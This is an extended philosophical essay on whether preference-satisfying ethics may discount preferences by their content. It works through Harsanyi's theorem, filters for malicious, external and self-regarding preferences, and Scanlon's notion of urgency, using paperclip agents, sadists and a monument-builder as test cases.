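The general argument is that helping someone on their own terms means giving them what they would most want after full reflection. Any content factor other than 1 will sometimes lead the helper to give them something they want less. The recipient's preferences already reflect how much he cares about each thing, so the factor must come from the helper, who is therefore substituting her will for his.

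How serious this is depends on whether there are objective facts about value. If there are, a helper who overrides her friend's wishes may at least be right about what is good for him, and the dispute is the familiar one about paternalism. Subjectivists, who think that what is valuable depends on each agent's own attitudes after reflection, can't defend her this way. Suppose a grandmother gives a boy a guide to wildflowers when he wants a games console. If there is no fact about which present is better for him, their preferences simply conflict, and she gets her way because she is paying.

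Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy" similarly holds that a person's own preferences are the ultimate standard of what is good or bad for that person. Critics doubt that we can exclude everyone else's values so completely. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, argues that we need a non-subjective moral basis for comparing how well off different people are. If so, even a content-neutral helper makes value judgements when she decides how much one person's wish weighs against another's.

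She also has to decide which wishes are genuine. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, counts only idealised preferences. If a drug addict thinks carefully about whether to quit, Harsanyi takes whatever he decides as his real preference, even if he decides to carry on. Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or tastes people persuade themselves they have because they are fashionable.

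These tests concern how someone came to want something and whether they would still want it after reflection, so a paperclip agent could pass them. But someone has to choose the tests, and Tomasik concedes that different ways of idealising preferences may produce very different results.

A more basic objection is that declining to help with a project is different from imposing your will. If I give food to anyone who wants it but never give paperclips, the paperclip agents can still make their own, and those who also like food will be glad to have it. I have helped them less than I might have, but I haven't imposed my will on them, as I would if I confiscated their steel.

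Adding up preferences offers little protection against that sort of interference. Tomasik notes that preference utilitarianism may require a person to act against her own wishes to satisfy other people's. When preferences conflict, whoever decides has to frustrate somebody. If we left someone to be tortured so that a paperclip factory could be built, it would be little comfort to them that we had considered everyone's wishes and not just our own.

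### When everyone agrees

That reply is less convincing when there is no conflict. Suppose everyone in a population likes both food and paperclips. Option X gives each person food worth 5 to them and no paperclips. Option Y gives each person food worth 2 and paperclips worth 6. Everyone prefers Y, by 8 to 5. If we multiply preferences for paperclips by 0.1, X still scores 5 per person, but Y scores only 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. Content weighting therefore ranks X above Y, even though everyone prefers Y.

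A milder discount doesn't solve the problem. With a factor of 0.9, Y beats X again. But suppose everybody would happily give up food worth 9.5 for paperclips worth 10. The paperclips score 9, so the exchange makes things worse on the weighted view. For any factor below 1, there is an exchange that everyone wants but that counts as a change for the worse on this view.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that shows how much follows from respecting unanimity. It concerns prospects, which give each possible outcome some probability. According to expected utility theory, we can assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, it has three premises:

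1. Each individual's preferences follow expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of prospects follows it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the moral ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that

u = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*,

where u is the moral value of an outcome, *u*ᵢ is its utility for individual *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b* are constants. Nothing in these premises guarantees that the weights *a*ᵢ are positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk secure this with a stronger requirement: a prospect is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

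They also explain why values are added across people. Ann would like an apple and her neighbour would like a strawberry. Anyone who doesn't get their favourite gets a coconut, which both like least. We could toss a coin and give both their favourites on heads and coconuts on tails, or we could use the coin to decide which one gets their favourite. Each has a 50 per cent chance either way, so neither minds which we do, and the moral ranking must treat the two procedures as equally good. If two coconuts have value 0, then half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing her neighbour alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the two separate values.

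The formula contains a weight for each individual but none for food or paperclips. A person's utility already includes everything she wants, in proportion to how strongly she wants it. If we change those proportions, we will sometimes contradict what everyone prefers.

Some philosophers accept the unanimity requirement when outcomes are certain but reject it for risky prospects. That distinction doesn't help defend content weighting here, because both X and Y are certain.

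A defender of content weighting might instead follow everyone's wishes when they agree, and apply the factor of 0.1 only when they disagree. But this rule ranks the options in a circle. Suppose there are two people and a further option, Z, that gives all the available food to one of them.

| Option | First person gets | Second person gets | Total with paperclips at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Food worth 5 | Food worth 5 | 10 |
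| Y | Food worth 2, paperclips worth 6 | Food worth 2, paperclips worth 6 | 5.2 |
| Z | Food worth 9 | Nothing | 9 |

The two people disagree about X and Z, so the rule compares totals and ranks X above Z. They also disagree about Z and Y, and by the same method Z ranks above Y. But both people prefer Y to X, so the rule ranks Y above X. Whichever option we choose, the rule ranks another above it. This violates transitivity, an axiom of expected utility theory that rules out such cycles.

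### What unanimity leaves open

The theorem is less help to agents who want only paperclips. For such an agent, multiplying preferences for paperclips by 0.1 has the same effect as giving the agent a weight of 0.1, and Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weight. Harsanyi noted that other considerations might still influence people's relative weights, and that further postulates could prevent this only as far as comparisons between people have an objective basis. So the unanimity argument succeeds against discounting preferences for paperclips when people also want other things, but on its own it doesn't rule out discounting them in the standard example, where agents want nothing else.

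Protecting them would require a principle of impartiality. Mongin later explains that an anonymity condition makes the formula symmetric between individuals. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk propose that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Someone who weights preferences by content can accept this and still deny that satisfying a preference for paperclips raises an agent's well-being as much as satisfying an equally strong preference for food.

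Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that the theorem neither assumes nor proves that we can compare well-being between people. Amartya Sen objected that it also doesn't show that utility, which we measure by looking at gambles, rises in proportion to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2. Adding up utilities then favours equality, although total well-being is the same. Utility might also fail to rise in proportion to how intensely people want things.

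Harsanyi's original theorem also takes the population as fixed. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends it to populations of different sizes, without assuming expected utility theory for individuals or society.

The main reply to the unanimity argument is that we have to respect unanimity only about welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, state the theorem in terms of what is good for people, not what they prefer. If food makes people better off and paperclips don't, X is better than Y for everyone, by 5 to 2, so respecting unanimity now means choosing X.

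In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi lets readers take "preferences" to mean idealised ones, or even what people *ought* to prefer by some ethical standard, but he warns that the ethical reading would strip his postulates of most of their individualistic meaning. Leaving preferences for paperclips out of welfare because paperclips are pointless seems to be what he warned against. He didn't think every preference should count, however, and later excluded antisocial ones.

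Limiting unanimity to welfare also has awkward results for preferences that nobody finds pointless. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. You can give them five units of pleasure each, or give nine to Sally and none to Bob. If welfare consists only of pleasure, you should give them five each, because that produces ten units in total rather than nine. Unanimity about welfare doesn't rule this out, since Bob is better off with the equal split and Sally with the unequal one. You would be choosing the equal split for their benefit, even though they both want Sally to have the nine, would still want it on reflection, and will be angry when they find out.

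One defence of overruling them is that counting Bob's wish would count Sally's pleasure twice, once as hers and again as the thing Bob wants. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, argues that we should use happiness instead of informed preferences. When people's informed preferences differ from their happiness purely out of concern for others, using those preferences leads to multiple counting. Under this proposal, any happiness Bob gets from seeing Sally happy would still count.

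This may be a good reason to leave out Bob's wish, but it doesn't apply to paperclips, because we haven't already counted a paperclip agent's paperclips as part of somebody else's welfare. Anyone who wants to leave out the agent's preference needs a separate reason to think that satisfying it does the agent no good.

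## Preferences about other people and malicious preferences

Imagine a patch of desert with one person in it. A huge number of sadists scattered across the universe want there to be suffering in that patch. They will never find out what happens there, so nothing we do can please or disappoint them. Suppose the person's preference not to suffer has strength 1,000,000 and each sadist's preference has strength 1. If there are more than a million sadists, the content-neutral view implies that we should torture the person.

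As with the paperclip factory, some people will object only to adding up so many small preferences. Others would let one person be tortured to spare an astronomical number of people a mild injury, but still think that the sadists' wishes carry no weight, however many sadists there are. The sums can be the same in both cases, so these people must be objecting to what the sadists want.

The usual response is to filter preferences by whom they concern. A narrow filter excludes only ill will towards others. A wider one excludes every preference about what other people get, and the widest excludes everything that isn't about the holder's own life. If a filter designed for sadists' preferences also excluded the paperclip agents' preference, we could explain why the agents' preference doesn't count without arguing that paperclips are worthless.

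### Ill will

Despite his principle of preference autonomy, Harsanyi excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. Idealising preferences wouldn't remove these, because a sadist may know all the relevant facts, reason very carefully and still want somebody to suffer.

Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences because, in his view, utilitarians base all moral commitments to other people on goodwill and sympathy. However much goodwill I have towards someone, it can't oblige me to help him hurt another person out of malice. He remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. If the desert sadists also want food, that preference still counts in full.

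It isn't clear that this reason justifies giving malicious preferences a weight of zero. When two people want the same job, my goodwill towards one doesn't oblige me to disappoint the other, but I still count both preferences. Goodwill towards a sadist might likewise give me a small reason to want him to get what he wants, which my goodwill towards his victim would normally outweigh. Excluding malicious preferences is also hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's judge, who has an equal chance of being anyone, including a sadist, and would then have the sadist's preferences.

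Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart held the contrary view. Smart imagined a universe containing only a sadist who wrongly believes that others are in torment and delights in this. He was inclined to think this universe better than an empty one. His case differs from that of the desert sadists, where the suffering is real but the sadists get no pleasure from it. We could agree with Smart that the deluded sadist's pleasure is good and still give the desert sadists' preference no weight.

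John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), excludes some of the same preferences on different grounds. He objects that if people enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves, a utilitarian has to count the enjoyment in proportion to its intensity, and can condemn it only if it does more harm than good. On Rawls's theory, the principles of justice are those people would agree to if nobody knew their place in society, and equal liberty is one of them. Someone who enjoys other people's lesser liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, because it depends on violating a principle he would have agreed to. His claim would fail for the same reason if he wanted others to stay unfree merely because it kept wages low, so we needn't examine his motives.

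Harsanyi's filter requires us to examine motives, which can be hard to sort. A tennis player wants to win, so she wants her opponent to lose, but she needn't bear him any ill will. A torture victim may want her torturer to spend years in a miserable prison, and this is surely resentment. If we think her wish should count for something, we have to separate justified from unjustified ill will, which requires a theory of what people deserve. Harsanyi saw the appeal of a more general account. He cites the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we are obliged to respect only *legitimate* interests, but he complains that Nelson gave no clear criterion of legitimacy.

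The filter can also reject an outcome that everyone concerned prefers. Suppose two brothers hate each other, and each would lose a finger if the other lost one too. Each wants to keep his own finger with strength 3 and wants his brother to lose one with strength 4. Both prefer the mutual injury, by 4 to 3, so the content-neutral view recommends it. Once we leave out malice, only the two preferences for keeping fingers remain, and the injury frustrates both. Many people will agree with the filtered verdict, even if the brothers would still want the exchange after full reflection. If these people are right, an outcome isn't always better when everyone prefers it, which weakens the unanimity argument against content weighting.

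Paperclip agents pass this filter because they are indifferent to us, not malicious. We could make the filter stricter by counting only agents who have some goodwill towards others. Then we would ignore an agent that cares only about paperclips, but fully count the paperclip preference of an agent that also cares a little about other people. That would be a strange result, because both agents want the same paperclips. The stricter filter would also exclude mice and newborn babies, who show no concern for the rest of us either.

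### External preferences and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding a wider range of preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes his distinction between personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them does or gets, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count in distributing goods and opportunities.

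This filter excludes kind preferences as well as cruel ones. To see why someone might want this, suppose two patients need the last dose of a medicine, and each has a preference of strength 100 to recover. One has no friends, and the other has fifty acquaintances who each have a preference of strength 1 that she recover. On the content-neutral view, the popular patient gets the medicine by 150 to 100. Nobody is malicious, but the result seems unfair to the patient with no friends. If we leave out external preferences, the two patients have an equal claim.

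Dworkin at first described the problem as a form of double counting, because the popular patient's preference would count once on her own account and again through her friends. H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody's preference counts twice, because the friends have preferences of their own and each of these counts once. If we discard the friends' preferences, he argued, we undercount the friends and so fail to treat people as equals ourselves.

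In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin answers that Hart's complaint would have some force if we were counting votes. Someone who votes for another person's success has used up his vote, and if we discard it he has no say. But a person can add a preference without weakening the ones he already has. Suppose one of the friends wants a bicycle with strength 4 and the patient's recovery with strength 1. He contributes 5 to the sum, while a neighbour who wants a bicycle just as much and has never heard of the patient contributes 4. If we ignore the friend's wish about the patient, both contribute 4, and the friend has as much say over his own life as his neighbour.

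Whether Dworkin or Hart is right depends on how we compare the strengths of different people's preferences. If we compare how intensely people want things, somebody who cares about more things has more influence on the total, as Dworkin says. But under the zero-one rule, which gives everyone a scale of the same length, preferences work much more like votes. A man who cares about other people as much as about himself uses half his scale on them, and loses half his influence if we ignore those wishes. Hart's complaint is then fair, unless we stretch the man's remaining preferences to fill the scale.

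Tomasik raises the same worry about double counting and is unsure about it. If everybody cared about everybody, helping people would benefit each of them mainly through its effects on the others. He finds this odd, but thinks it may seem odd only because our world is so different, with most of us keeping a large share of our concern for ourselves.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious, where it makes their preferences diverge from their own welfare. On this view, the desert sadists' preferences don't count, because the outcome makes no difference to how they feel. A mother's preference that her daughter survive a shipwreck doesn't count either if the mother will never learn what happened, though the daughter's own interest in surviving still counts.

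### Preferences that deny equality

Dworkin says he meant "double counting" only to summarise his argument, which is about why adding up preferences seems a fair way to make decisions. He thinks the appeal of adding them up depends on treating people as equals, by putting everyone's preferences on the same scales and weighting them only for intensity.

Suppose a constitution counts Sarah's preferences twice as much as anyone else's. This doesn't treat people as equals. Now suppose the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count double. If officials include these people's preference in their calculations, Sarah will receive far more than she otherwise would, much as she would under the first constitution.

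A utilitarian can reply that she counts this preference only because people have it, and doesn't agree with them that Sarah should get more. Dworkin answers with the example of a Nazi, who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. Unlike a taste for poetry, the Nazi's preference amounts to a theory of justice that conflicts with utilitarianism. The utilitarian has to regard this theory as false, since her own theory implies that nobody is more entitled than anyone else to have their preferences satisfied. So she can't consistently hold both that officials should try to defeat the Nazi's theory and that they should work as hard to satisfy his preference as any other.

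*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won, it would win on utilitarian grounds, and winning that way would undermine his claim that his theory is true. Dworkin accepts that a theory that used everyone's preferences only to choose between constitutions could consistently count the Nazi's preference. But he thinks utilitarianism is more ambitious, because it is offered as the constitution itself.

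The doubt seems justified. A rule that counts everyone equally can have very unequal results, as it does whenever many people want something that is bad for a few. One can still object to the reason the minority loses. Hart thought that when a majority outweighs a minority, this shows only that the minority is too small. Dworkin agrees if, for example, the majority is protecting its own safety. But if the majority gets its way only because we count its disapproval of how the minority lives, then the minority suffers because other people find its way of life disgusting, which is hard to reconcile with treating everyone as equals.

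Dworkin applies the same standard to preferences he shares. Hart suggested that the disinterested preferences of liberals tipped the balance in favour of repealing England's laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and asked how counting those preferences could have wronged anybody. Dworkin replies that people should campaign and vote for what they think is just, but that the number of people who want a reform isn't part of the case for it. In his view, the case for repeal would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it.

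It is less clear that this argument applies to the desert sadists. Their preference is external because it is about what happens to someone else, but they needn't have any theory about who deserves what. They want somebody to suffer in the desert and don't care who it is. Unlike the Nazi, they don't deny anyone's equality, and they might readily agree that the victim's preferences matter as much as their own.

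Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, argues that if we judge outcomes only by how far people get what they want, we can't distinguish what a starving man gains from a meal from what he gains when someone indulges his sadism. "Laundering" means removing the objectionable preferences before adding up the rest. Goodin thinks that people's own preferences can justify this, because people have preferences about what they want. A man who is ashamed of his spite may well prefer that nobody act on it. But this defence doesn't justify excluding the preferences of a sadist who approves of his sadism, or of a paperclip agent that has reflected on its goal and is entirely happy with it.

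Dworkin's filter doesn't exclude paperclip agents, because a preference for paperclips on an empty moon isn't about what anybody else does or gets. We could stretch the term "external" to cover every preference that isn't about what its holder does or gets, but then we would need new reasons for the filter, because the paperclip agents aren't asking us to give anyone less consideration. Their factory would use steel that other people want, but so would satisfying an ordinary personal preference, such as wanting a bicycle.

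Dworkin's argument even gives paperclip agents some protection. He holds that utilitarians who discount preferences for being ignoble can no longer claim to treat people as equals. His example is push-pin, a children's game that Bentham compared with poetry. A utilitarian may think a life of poetry is better than a life of push-pin, but her theory of justice doesn't allow her to favour the poet's preferences over the push-pin player's. If we give preferences for paperclips a tenth of their normal weight because we find them contemptible, we discount them in the way Dworkin objects to.

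This protection may not cover preferences about paperclips on distant moons, however. Dworkin takes the aim of utilitarian politics to be satisfying as many as possible of people's goals *for their own lives*. If the existence of paperclips elsewhere isn't part of an agent's own life, this restriction already excludes the agent's preference for it, and the restriction needs its own defence.

### Preferences about one's own life

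The best-known argument for this restriction comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten their meeting, the stranger is cured. Under what Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, the best thing for someone is whatever best fulfils all their desires, so the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

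Parfit may still have the preference after he forgets the stranger, since people don't lose their preferences whenever they stop thinking about them, and a reminder might revive this one. If forgetting does end the preference, the cure has nothing left to satisfy, but we can change the story so that he remembers the stranger and keeps hoping for years without hearing any news. It still seems odd to say that the cure is good for Parfit.

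He considers replacing the Unrestricted Theory with the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about the holder's own life. Such preferences needn't be about the holder's experiences. If I strongly want other people not to deceive me, it is bad for me if they do, even if I never find out. The Success Theory therefore handles the private diary better than Dworkin's distinction does. The owner's wish that her guest leave it alone is about what someone else does, but also clearly about her own life.

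Parfit also describes an exile who tried to bring up his children well and will never learn what became of them. One is unemployable because of the education his father gave him, another has had a breakdown, and a third has become a petty thief. According to the Success Theory, if these failures are partly due to the exile's mistakes as a parent, his life has gone worse, because he badly wanted to be a good parent.

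The Success Theory excludes the preference of an agent that simply wants more paperclips to exist. Covering a distant moon in paperclips would not benefit that agent. But suppose another agent has spent her life designing a paperclip factory and wants her work to succeed. If we build the factory from her plans, we satisfy a preference about her own life, even though, like the exile, she will never hear about it. The two agents may want the same paperclips equally strongly, but the theory counts only the designer's preference.

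It can be difficult to say which preferences are about one's own life. Parfit mentions someone who wants his life to be such that all his desires are fulfilled. Counting this preference would bring back all his other preferences, including those not about his life, so Parfit denies that it is really about his life. The same reply applies to an agent who claims to want *to live in a universe full of paperclips*. The opposite problem arises with a man who wants no Jewish neighbours. His preference is about his own street, but he has it only because of his contempt for other people. A filter based only on what a preference is explicitly about would not exclude it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, puts personal preferences that are based on external ones under a separate heading.

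Parfit's example also isn't enough to justify the filter. Even if the stranger's cure isn't good for Parfit, we can't conclude that his wish has no moral weight unless we also assume that a preference matters only if satisfying it makes its holder better off. Anyone who thought we should let Bob give up his share of pleasure for Sally's sake has already rejected this assumption, so they can agree with everything Parfit says about the stranger and still give weight to preferences for paperclips.

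She may also be reluctant to discard the many other preferences that aren't chiefly about the holder's own life. Harsanyi points out that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. Tomasik lists people who want less poverty, more tolerance, fewer human rights abuses or less suffering among wild animals. He says that he himself wants to actually reduce suffering, not merely feel that he has.

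For parents and many reformers, the loss is smaller than it appears. If we ignore a mother's wish that her son recover, we still count the son's wish to recover. If we ignore a reformer's wish to end poverty, we still count what poor people want for themselves. But a conservationist may want a barren valley to stay untouched even though no animals live there and nobody will ever visit it, and no one else's preference can stand in for hers. The filter gives her preference and the paperclip agent's zero weight for the same reason.

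The mourners who want their memorial on an empty moon may not do any better. If the memorial isn't part of their own lives, a million mourners have a total of 0, as do a million paperclip agents, and we are back to tossing a coin for the steel. Mourning your own dead is plausibly part of your life, just as being a parent is, but then it is harder to deny that paperclips are part of the life of an agent devoted to them. Anyone who is confident that the memorial should come first needs a different reason.

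The following table shows how each filter treats the main examples.

| Preference | Excluding ill will | Excluding external preferences | Counting only the holder's own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadists want suffering in the desert | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Sarah's admirers want her to get more | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| A parent wants her child to do well | Counts | Excluded | Excluded, except for her own success as a parent |
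| A conservationist wants a barren valley left alone | Counts | Counts, unless she mainly wants to restrict what others do | Excluded |
| A paperclip agent wants paperclips on an empty moon | Counts | Counts, unless we stretch the definition | Excluded, unless making them is its life's work |

### Sadists and paperclips on a whiteboard

Most of us feel that the sadists are a much worse case than the paperclip agents, but it is hard to explain why on a content-neutral theory. Suppose a million and one sadists each have a preference of strength 1 for suffering in the desert, and the person there has a preference of strength 1,000,000 against it.

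Suppose a million and one paperclip agents want the same patch of desert covered in paperclips, each with strength 1, and a conservationist wants it to stay sand, with strength 1,000,000. The numbers are the same as in the case of the sadists. If the majority should get its way about the sand, why shouldn't it get its way about the suffering? The sadists have preferences too, and if we exclude those preferences because they appal us, we are again deciding the matter by our own will.

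One answer is that the person in the desert suffers and the conservationist need not. This difference is obviously important, but we have stipulated that their preferences are equally strong, so anyone who relies on it has accepted that something besides the strength of preferences matters.

A better answer is that the whiteboard leaves out how one agent's preference depends on another's. If the conservationist stopped caring about the desert, the paperclip agents would want their paperclips just as much, and nobody would object. But if the person in the desert stopped minding what people did to her, so that she no longer suffered, the sadists wouldn't have what they wanted. They need someone to be in a state that she desperately wants to escape, whereas the paperclip agents conflict with the conservationist only because they happen to want the same sand.

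We can detect this difference without deciding whether paperclips are worth having, by asking whether a preference could still be satisfied if nobody minded. The tennis player's preference passes this test because she would still win if her opponent didn't care about losing. If the torture victim wants her torturer to be miserable, her preference fails, so anyone who thinks it should count will find the test too strict. The test also doesn't show that preferences like the sadists' should have zero weight. But it does give anyone who aims to satisfy preferences a reason to treat those preferences differently, because satisfying one of them always frustrates some other preference.

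This answer excludes the sadists' preferences but not the paperclip agents', so it can't justify discounting paperclips. It also does little to protect the person in the desert. Suppose a million and one collectors replace the sadists and want a certain rare pattern of brain activity to occur there. The pattern is agony, but the collectors don't care how it feels and would be just as satisfied if it felt like nothing. Their preference passes the test, and on the content-neutral view it outweighs hers. The same is true of the paperclip agents whose factory we could build instead of rescuing someone from torture. The victim is in just as much pain whether she is outweighed by sadists, collectors or paperclip agents. If she has an equally good complaint in all three cases, it must rest on how bad the pain is for her, since the others' motives are so different.

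## Urgent needs and pointless wants

Someone in agony seems to have a stronger claim on us than a collector of rare brain patterns, even if their desires are equally strong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls the importance of a claim its urgency. We judge urgency by the kind of interest at stake, not just by how much the claimant wants something.

### A monument and a decent diet

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man evidently wants the monument more than he wants to eat properly. But Scanlon thinks the man has a weaker claim to other people's help in building it than he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

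Suppose the man wants the monument with strength 10 and enough food with strength 6. His neighbour is also short of food and wants enough to eat with strength 6. If we can pay for only one thing, then on the content-neutral view we should pay for the monument. If Scanlon is right, her food should probably come before his monument. Multiplying the strength of preferences for monuments by anything less than 0.6 would give that result, though Scanlon's remark is about the strength of claims and he gives no number.

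The man's preference for building a monument passes the filters that exclude ill will, preferences about other people, and preferences about anything beyond the holder's own life. He bears nobody malice, he isn't trying to decide what others get, and building the monument is a large part of his life. We can also suppose that he has thought about it carefully. If his claim is still weaker than his neighbour's, the reason must have something to do with the difference between monuments and food.

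A defender of the content-neutral view might object that the man's willingness to go hungry shows only what he would choose. He may crave food far more than the monument and simply be good at ignoring his hunger. If strength means intensity, food could then win without any discount. This may be true of many real ascetics, but we can stipulate that this man feels his hunger less keenly than his devotion, and Scanlon's verdict would seem to stay the same.

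The verdict also doesn't require us to control how the man lives. If we give him rice and he sells it to buy stone, we needn't stop him. Urgency concerns what he can ask of others, and he can still use his own ranking to decide what to do with his share.

What we should do is less clear if we could give him rice or stone equally easily and nobody else is affected. He would rather have the stone, so insisting on rice seems pointless. We could follow his wishes when he is the only person concerned and consult urgency only when people's claims conflict. But such a rule can rank three options in a circle, as happened with food and paperclips. Scanlon can avoid this problem more easily than a utilitarian can, because he can treat urgency as a guide to what people may claim from one another without ranking every possible outcome. A utilitarian who turns urgency into a content factor has to rank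 them all.

### What makes a claim urgent

Moral arguments often need a standard for comparing one person's benefits with another's sacrifices. Scanlon explains at the start of his paper, reprinted in 2003, that we need one to tell whether shares are equal, and usually to defend a system of rights as well. He calls a standard subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. If a committee drew up a list of basic needs without simply copying down what each claimant wanted, its list would be objective in this sense, even if there were no facts about value for the committee to discover.

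Scanlon observes that subjective standards give results that strongly conflict with our intuitions about urgency, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones. But he admits that the reasons why we *should* use them seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". Our reasoning would be circular if, for example, we said that hunger matters more than the monument because people owe each other food but not monuments, and then said that they owe each other food because hunger is more urgent.

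Two decades later, Scanlon partly accepted this connection. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) rejects the common assumption that we use a single notion of well-being to make our own choices, to decide what to promote for our friends and as the raw material for moral argument. He thinks the measures we use in moral argument are already moral, because ideas about what people owe each other help shape them. He cites Rawls's primary goods, such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, and Amartya Sen's capabilities, such as being healthy and able to take part in social life. Two people could be equal by either measure even if one is much happier and more successful, because both measures cover only what social institutions are responsible for providing.

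This explains the monument case well. Even if the man is right that his life would go better with the monument than with a decent diet, other people may have no duty to pay for it. But someone who believes that we owe paperclip agents their paperclips can accept all this and draw up a different list of urgent interests. To persuade her, we would need a reason for our list that doesn't already assume what people owe each other.

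The philosopher Thomas Nagel offers what may be such a reason in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If I have a bad headache, anybody has a reason to want it to stop. If I badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, my reason to try may be much stronger than my reason to want the headache gone, but other people have very little reason to care whether I reach the top. Hausman applies the same idea to the Boston baseball fans who were desperate for their team to win in 2004. He thinks their happiness when it won gave other people some reason to be glad, but their preference alone gave none.

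It seems plausible that people can see why a headache is bad without sharing my ambitions. But if they have even "very little reason" to help one climber, a large enough crowd of climbers could outweigh the headache. Hausman avoids this by giving the fans' bare preference no weight, but then we have to say that ignoring the dead grandfather's wishes or reading the private diary is also no loss in itself.

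### Whether choice explains it

Perhaps the monument has a weaker claim because the man chose to build it, whereas nobody chooses to need food. Cohen (1989) develops a view of this kind in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*. He thinks a large part of the aim of equality is to remove the effects of brute luck, meaning luck that doesn't result from a risk the person could have avoided. On his view, people should generally bear the burdens of their genuine choices, and others should help them with burdens they didn't choose.

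If this explains the monument case, what a preference is about matters only because we tend to choose our projects but not our needs. Scanlon, as Cohen reports, thinks choice is only a sign that a taste is peripheral or idiosyncratic. On his view, we don't compensate people for expensive tastes they have chosen, because they might never have had those tastes, which makes the tastes peripheral or idiosyncratic.

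To tell these explanations apart, we need burdens that people didn't choose but that still don't seem to call for compensation. Scanlon describes someone whose religion makes her feel especially guilty. She accepts the religion's burdens because she thinks it is right, so it would be odd to compensate her for the bad luck of having it. Cohen doesn't think he can reply that she chose it. People mostly get their religion, like their language, from their upbringing, and a convinced believer can't decide to stop believing any more than she can decide to stop believing that the world is round.

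Cohen thinks that some religious burdens give people a claim to help, since it isn't strange for a poor or lame person to ask for the cost of transport to a pilgrimage. But he accepts that he must revise his view somewhat in light of Scanlon's case against him.

The paperclip agent is more like the believer than like someone who carelessly developed a taste for expensive wine. It never chose to want paperclips, so if choice were all that mattered, it would have a better claim to our help than a man who took up monument-building on a whim. It also wouldn't welcome our treating its preference as a misfortune, and would refuse any treatment that removed it. We therefore can't discount its preference on the grounds that it should bear the consequences of its choices. Cohen could still deny that paperclips are an advantage to the agent, because he agrees with Scanlon that we have to assess advantages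 partly by an objective standard. But that objection would rest on a judgement about paperclips, not on whether the agent chose to want them.

### Grapefruit for Jones and Smith

If people distinguish needs from other preferences, they should treat them differently even when the numbers are the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, looked for such differences by asking people to divide goods between two individuals, neither of whom had a prior claim to them. They argue that theories of justice should be tested against people's ethical judgements, and that a rule that conflicts significantly with those judgements is untenable. They add that a good enough theory might eventually lead us to reject some judgements, but they thought the subject was very far from that point.

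Most proposed rules give equal shares to two people who are alike in every relevant respect. Yaari and Bar-Hillel ask which respects are relevant, and concentrate on differences in needs, tastes and beliefs. A related study, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, asks how to divide 12 grapefruit most justly between Jones and Smith. Smith may need more grapefruit than Jones, like them more or less, or merely think them less nutritious than Jones does.

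Suppose we have 12 grapefruit to divide between Jones, who gets 2 units of benefit from each, and Smith, who gets 1. Giving Jones 4 and Smith 8 benefits them equally, at 8 units each, while giving Jones all 12 produces the greatest total, 24 units. A rule based only on these numbers must give the same division whether the units measure a vitamin that both men need or the enjoyment they get from eating.

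Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents were much readier to make up for a difference in needs than for a similar difference in tastes. This is some evidence that people use an objective standard when they compare claims, as Scanlon thought.

But the evidence doesn't show why respondents do this. They may think people are responsible for their tastes, as Cohen's view would suggest, or they may not trust someone who says he enjoys grapefruit less. They might also care more about equality in health than about equality in pleasure, and still think a unit of pleasure adds as much to the total as a unit of health. And a liking for grapefruit is an ordinary taste that most people can understand, so we can't infer from how people treat it what they would think about wanting something that seems pointless.

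### Grass, radios and a tennis ball

Urgency depends on how badly someone fares without a thing, not on whether the thing is worth wanting. This matters when the mourners and the paperclip agents want the same steel. Scanlon's own example of a preference that isn't urgent is one for a monument. If neither project is urgent, urgency gives us no reason to prefer the memorial, and we must again toss a coin. Those who would send the steel to the mourners presumably think memorials are worth wanting and paperclips on an empty moon aren't.

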